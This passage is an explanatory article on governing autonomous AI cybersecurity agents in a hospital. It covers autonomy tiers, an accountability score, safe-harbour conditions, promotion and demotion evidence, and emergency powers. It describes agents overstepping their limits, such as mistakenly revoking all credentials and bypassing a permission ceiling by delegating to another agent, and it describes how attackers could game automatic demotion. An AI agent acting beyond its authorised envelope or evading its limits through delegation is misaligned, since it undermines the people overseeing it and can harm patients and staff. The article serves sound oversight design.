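| Advisory | Proposes, and a person decides | Tier 1: ordinary AI governance | 1 or 2 |
| Reversible automated | Acts, if people can undo the action within a set time | Tier 2: risk assessment, override, logs, rollback and safety updates | 3 or 4 |
| High-impact automated | Acts under prior authorisation, with compulsory review afterwards | Tier 3: all of the safe harbour, formal authorisation, independent validation, financial cover and reporting | 3 or 4 |
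| Halt | Stops, with its powers cut to a minimum | None | 0 |

The third state is not entirely clear. Its definition allows the agent to act first, with review afterwards, but elsewhere Kang and colleagues require two people to approve high-impact actions on identities, customer-facing systems or policies shared between customers. Those actions would be at level 2 in the hospital. A deployer that adopts the framework should specify whether "authorisation" means a standing permission or a fresh approval each time.

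The paper also measures human oversight as the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time. Suppose the hospital's analysts do this for the imaging server in 14 of 20 night drills and 19 of 20 day drills. The probability is then about 0.7 at night and 0.95 by day, so the same action could be given a higher autonomy level at noon than at 02:40.

### An accountability score and a safe harbour

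After an incident, SecODD combines three findings into a score for how strongly the deployer should answer for the action:

L = α × (outside the envelope) + β × (1 − probability of intervention) + γ × (safe harbour broken)

The first and last brackets are 1 if true and 0 if false. Policymakers choose the weights α, β and γ. The score organises the evidence, since each term corresponds to a document or log that investigators can check, but it isn't a sum of money.

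Suppose the agent isolates a server by day, outside its envelope, when the probability of intervention is 0.95. It isolates another at night, inside its envelope, when the probability is 0.7. The safe harbour is intact both times. With all weights at 1, the first incident scores 1.05 and the second 0.3. If β is raised to 5, they score 1.25 and 1.5, so the second ranks as more serious. Nobody has calibrated the weights, so the score can't yet be used to decide which incident is worse. It also leaves out the size of the harm, so isolating a laptop can score the same as isolating the imaging server.

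Other parties may share the responsibility. For each one, the framework records its role, authority and duty, and the evidence it should hold. Investigators then ask which control failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. For example, the deployer might be responsible for a missing log, and the vendor for an unsafe update.

The Mitigation Safe Harbor has seven conditions, and a deployment qualifies only if it meets all of them:

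1. It has a dated version of its envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions beforehand and review them within a set time.
3. Independent testers have attacked the agent and checked it in shadow mode, within the envelope.
4. Logs that nobody can secretly alter record the inputs, versions, scores, commands and overrides.
5. The deployer installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
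6. People can override the agent through several channels, and rehearse overrides and rollbacks on a published schedule.
7. The deployer reports incidents after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

The hospital could meet the first six through its own work and its contracts. To meet the seventh, it would need a registry to report to, and none seems to exist for defence agents.

Kang and colleagues state that meeting the conditions gives no automatic legal immunity. The laws on public defibrillators, by contrast, do protect people who meet their conditions. The hospital could show a court that it met all seven conditions as evidence of reasonable care, but the stroke patient could still win the case.

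### Two invented failures

In the first of the paper's two scenarios, a Tier 2 agent sees a program renaming large numbers of files on an important server. It mistakes this for ransomware, disconnects the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account the service runs on. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, and customers lose the service.

The audit finds that the logs were complete, people could override the agent quickly enough and the rollback worked. The action fails the envelope check because the envelope did not include the migration. The deployer bears most of the responsibility because it did not connect the agent to its calendar of planned changes. The remedies are to limit the agent to giving advice when the calendar is missing, require two independent signs of ransomware before it acts, and suspend the permission if there are repeated false alarms on the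 same kind of server.

If the envelope doesn't mention migrations, a vendor might argue that the agent may act during one. The hospital can prevent that argument by stating that the agent may do only what the envelope lists.

The second scenario is a mass lockout. Many organisations ask staff for a six-digit code that their phone calculates from a shared secret and the time. In this scenario, maintenance has set the server's clock to the wrong time, so the server rejects correct codes. A Tier 3 agent mistakes the burst of failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes everyone's credentials.

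This action fails on the envelope and on human oversight, because the agent told people only after it had acted. Kang and colleagues would bar any agent from mass revocation without approval from both the security supervisor and the person responsible for the login system. If the clock looks wrong, the agent should switch to giving advice or stop. People can then use narrower measures, such as slowing logins or blocking the source of the failures.

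Both scenarios are invented, and the audit results follow from what the paper assumes about them. Neither scenario includes an attacker, although the paper warns that attackers will target the logs and guardrails. The framework's pass marks, such as having at least 95% of the required records, are defaults that each deployer can change. The paper recommends calibrating them with data from real security centres.

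### An owner and an expiry date

The Security Autonomy Matrix, a simpler tool for security managers, is a table with one row for each workflow, such as removing phishing emails. Each row states how independently the agent may read, change, send, spend or delete things, and who answers for it. It also records where a person can intervene, what risk remains, what would prompt a review of the decision and when the permission expires.

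SecODD is more useful at the moment of action and in the investigation afterwards, while the matrix is more useful in the months in between, when managers change jobs and forget what they allowed. When a row of the matrix expires, any autonomy above the row's level for individual approval drops back to that level until the owner renews the row. Neither tool has a formula for choosing the level, but the three-limit rule can supply one.

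The matrix separates changes that the agent can reverse by itself from those that need a saved copy. That test alone would treat isolating the imaging server the same as isolating a laptop, because the agent can reconnect both. The matrix's sample row distinguishes them by requiring a senior responder's approval for servers, and the hospital does so by putting the two actions in separate classes.

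Here is the hospital's completed table. The limits appear in the order law, people and evidence, and all entries are illustrative.

| Class of action | Limits | Ceiling | Reason | Owner | Evidence | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known malicious domain at the hospital's firewall | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | A wrong block does little harm and takes seconds to undo | Head of security | 90 days in shadow mode, monthly unblocking drills | 12 months |
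| Isolate one listed office laptop, within the hourly cap, with an analyst on duty | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | The safety case supports it | Head of IT | 7,500 decisions in shadow mode, 59 restoration drills, outside testers | 6 months |
| Disable one admissions clerk's account at night | 4, 4, 2 | 2 | Too few decisions so far | Head of security | All requests, approvals and refusals | 6 months |
| Isolate the imaging server | 4, 2, 2 | 2 | The analyst is too late to undo it in three night drills out of ten | Medical director | Night drills, planted wrong requests, supplier's consent | 3 months |
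| Revoke all credentials | 4, 1, 1 | 1 | One mistaken approval could lock out all staff for days | Head of IT | Yearly exercise on paper | 12 months |
| Install an emergency patch on ten office computers | 4, 2, 2 | 2 | Earlier patches prove little about a new one | Head of IT | Test and removal drill for that patch | One patch |
| Change a medical device's network access | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | Only staff at the bedside can see whether a patient depends on the device | Medical director | Manufacturer's conditions, timing drills | 12 months |
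| Probe the attacker's server | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | It may be a crime | Chief executive | Nightly check that the agent cannot reach outside machines | Never |

Each row has one owner, because two owners may each assume the other is watching. The medical director still needs the head of IT's agreement before changing the row for the imaging server.

Expiry must only lower an agent's level of autonomy, so the ban on probing has no end date. Permissions should expire on weekday mornings. If the permission to isolate laptops lapsed at midnight on a Saturday, two analysts would have to start approving every isolation.

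An agent could also get around its limit by asking another agent to act. For example, if the security provider's agent holds level 2 for laptops and the hospital's agent holds level 4, the provider's agent could ask the hospital's agent to take an action above level 2. AWS's example system gives a delegated action the lowest level held by any agent in the chain.

### What earns a higher level

Published schemes mostly let agents gain authority slowly and lose it quickly, but they are vague about how much evidence is enough. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) has four levels, from Intern to Principal. An agent must spend at least two weeks at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third. It needs more than 95% accuracy to reach the third level and more than 99% to reach the fourth. It must also pass security tests, show business value, have no critical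 incidents and obtain sign-off.

The framework doesn't specify how many decisions the accuracy figure must cover. An agent that is right 39 times out of 40 and one that is right 390 times out of 400 both score 97.5%, but at 95% confidence the first could have a true error rate of up to 11% and the second only about 4%. AWS's window of 50 actions leaves similar uncertainty, since even 50 correct actions in a row are consistent with a true error rate of almost 6%.

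Approval rates are weaker evidence than accuracy. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, traces a proposed cut-off of 95% of requests approved unchanged to one practitioner's article, which reports no supporting measurements. An agent that chose the wrong target every time would still have a 100% approval rate if a reviewer corrected the target and approved each request. Jarmak recommends recording corrections, refusals and requests that timed out, and judging each class of action separately.

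Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, require evidence and a recorded human decision for each promotion, so an agent can never promote itself. They measure how often people correct the agent, but warn that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend planting test cases. However, their formula requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting could never be promoted. The hospital should set a fixed limit on the rate instead.

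Suppose the head of security wants to raise the class for clerks' accounts from level 2 to level 3, with five minutes' notice. Before she looks at the record, she writes down four conditions:

- The agent has made at least 80 requests.
- With 95% confidence, no more than 15% of them are wrong.
- Analysts catch at least 16 of 20 planted wrong requests.
- Staff restore a disabled account within 15 minutes in all of 30 drills.

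After seven months the agent has made 80 requests. The analysts approved 76 unchanged, refused three and corrected one that named the wrong clerk. They caught 18 of the 20 planted requests, so they probably missed about one in ten of the real wrong requests too. She therefore counts five wrong requests instead of four, which gives an upper limit of about 13% on the error rate. All 30 drills succeeded. She signs the change, and the class moves to level 3.

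The analysts approved exactly 95% of requests without changes. That rate would have been the same if they had caught only five of the 20 planted requests. In that case, about 16 of the 80 real requests might have been wrong, and she would have had to refuse.

For some actions, a track record can never justify a higher ceiling. If the agent asks to isolate the imaging server four times in a year and is right every time, its true error rate could still be over 50%. Jarmak argues that where rare mistakes are severe, a clean local record may never be enough, and that some classes of action should always need a person's approval.

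### What lowers a level at once

Promotion can wait for a meeting, but demotion can't. The agent's permission for a class should drop to level 2 or lower automatically if:

- a wrongful action affects a patient
- the agent tries to act outside its envelope, even if the permission system stops it
- its logs or the calendar of planned changes are unavailable
- staff fail a drill for stopping the agent or restoring a system
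- wrongful actions in 30 days reach a set number

The last rule needs a trigger that chance alone will rarely set off, and seven wrongful isolations in 30 days is a reasonable one. The laptop safety case puts the rate below one wrongful isolation in 2,500 decisions. The agent makes 7,500 decisions in 30 days, so it should average fewer than three such mistakes. If its true rate is exactly at the limit, it will make seven or more in about 3% of months. If the true rate has risen to one in 1,000, it will do so in about 62% of months.

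*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for running large networks that similarly demotes an agent only for the category of incident in which it fails too often. The hospital's agent could lose level 4 for laptops but keep it for blocking domains.

Suppose the agent has wrongly isolated two laptops this month. On Tuesday at 10:05, new payroll software starts installing, and nobody has entered it in the calendar. The installer changes thousands of files, and by 10:20 the agent has isolated five laptops on two floors. At 10:40 the analyst confirms that all five were false alarms, which brings the month's count to seven and drops the class to level 2. When the installer reaches ten more floors that afternoon, the analyst refuses the agent's requests to isolate laptops there. The hourly caps alone would have let the agent isolate 30 of them, at a cost of $15,000.

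Staying at level 2 is expensive too. The hospital expects a real infection about every ten days, and the delay costs $50,000 each time, so level 2 costs up to $5,000 a day. A month at that level would cost far more than the false isolations, so the hospital should find the cause within a day or two.

The cause was the missing calendar entry, so the agent hasn't changed and its earlier record still counts. It has made 30,000 decisions with seven wrongful isolations, which supports a claim of about one in 2,300, just short of one in 2,500. Five of the seven share a cause, so that figure is rough. The head of IT can either keep the agent at level 2 until it has gone about 12 more days without a mistake, at a cost of up to $60,000, or accept a claim of one in 2,000, which allows about nine more wrongful isolations a year at a cost of $4,500.

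He sensibly chooses the second, but a manager could keep loosening the claim after every failure. The safety case should therefore set a limit in advance, such as one in 1,000, beyond which the board decides.

Attackers can exploit automatic demotion. They could provoke seven false isolations on Friday afternoon to get the agent demoted, then attack that night. Whenever the agent is demoted, the security team should therefore call in an extra analyst and keep the scripted rules running.

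### What a new model version resets

The laptop case already restarts its count when the model changes. Jarmak would restart it for changes to the instructions and the software around the model too, and points out that the record also reflects the people who reviewed the requests. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* likewise holds that a changed agent does not inherit its predecessor's permissions.

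| Change | Office laptops and other low-harm classes | Imaging server and other high-harm classes |
|---|---|---|
| Daily detection rules | Keep the level | Wait for a retest |
| New model, instructions, tools or source of data | Level 2 until the agent passes a replay of old alerts and 30 days in shadow mode | Level 1 until it passes all tests again |
| New kind of target | No permission until it has its own row | No permission until it has its own row |
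| New analysts or a new provider | Keep the level, repeat the drills within a month | Level 1 until they pass the drills |

AWS retests its example agent after every change to its instructions, settings or tools, and a single unauthorised action in the adversarial tests blocks the release. These tests are a good first check, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to include.

The hospital can avoid most of the disruption by keeping the old version live while the new one runs in shadow mode. Its contract should guarantee an overlap of at least 30 days. If the vendor releases a new model every two months, each version will spend half that time on trial. An advance agreement on minor updates, like the plans that medical regulators approve, would shorten some of those trials.

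SecODD's fifth condition creates a conflict here, because the vendor may want a safety-critical update installed within days. The hospital should install it on time and lower the affected classes of action to level 2, so it gets the repair without trusting the new version yet.

### Emergency powers

SecODD lets an envelope expand briefly. In its example, an agent may be allowed to isolate production systems that are normally off limits if there is a severe sign of ransomware and a recent check found the agent's own software intact.

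The hospital should write and rehearse emergency powers beforehand, because nobody can prepare a safety case while files are being encrypted. In an emergency, the hospital can raise the people limit if more staff join the response, and it can use evidence from emergency drills, but it can't go beyond what the law permits.

For example, the on-call manager and an analyst could together declare an emergency when files are changing on at least three computers. For the next 60 minutes, the agent may isolate up to 50 office laptops without approval and cut the imaging server's internet connection. It is still not allowed to isolate the server, touch a device attached to a patient or probe anyone else's machine. The powers end automatically after the hour unless the chief executive or a deputy renews them, which they can do only once. After that, people have to approve each action again.

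The agent may recommend declaring an emergency but may not declare one. Signals that an outsider can fake, such as failed logins, should not be enough to justify declaring one. The manager and the analyst must each be able to end the emergency alone, through separate channels, even if the login servers are down.

Someone outside the security team reviews each use of an emergency power the next working day. If the hospital declares three emergencies in a year and uses the same power each time, it should write an ordinary safety case for that power and add the power to the table.
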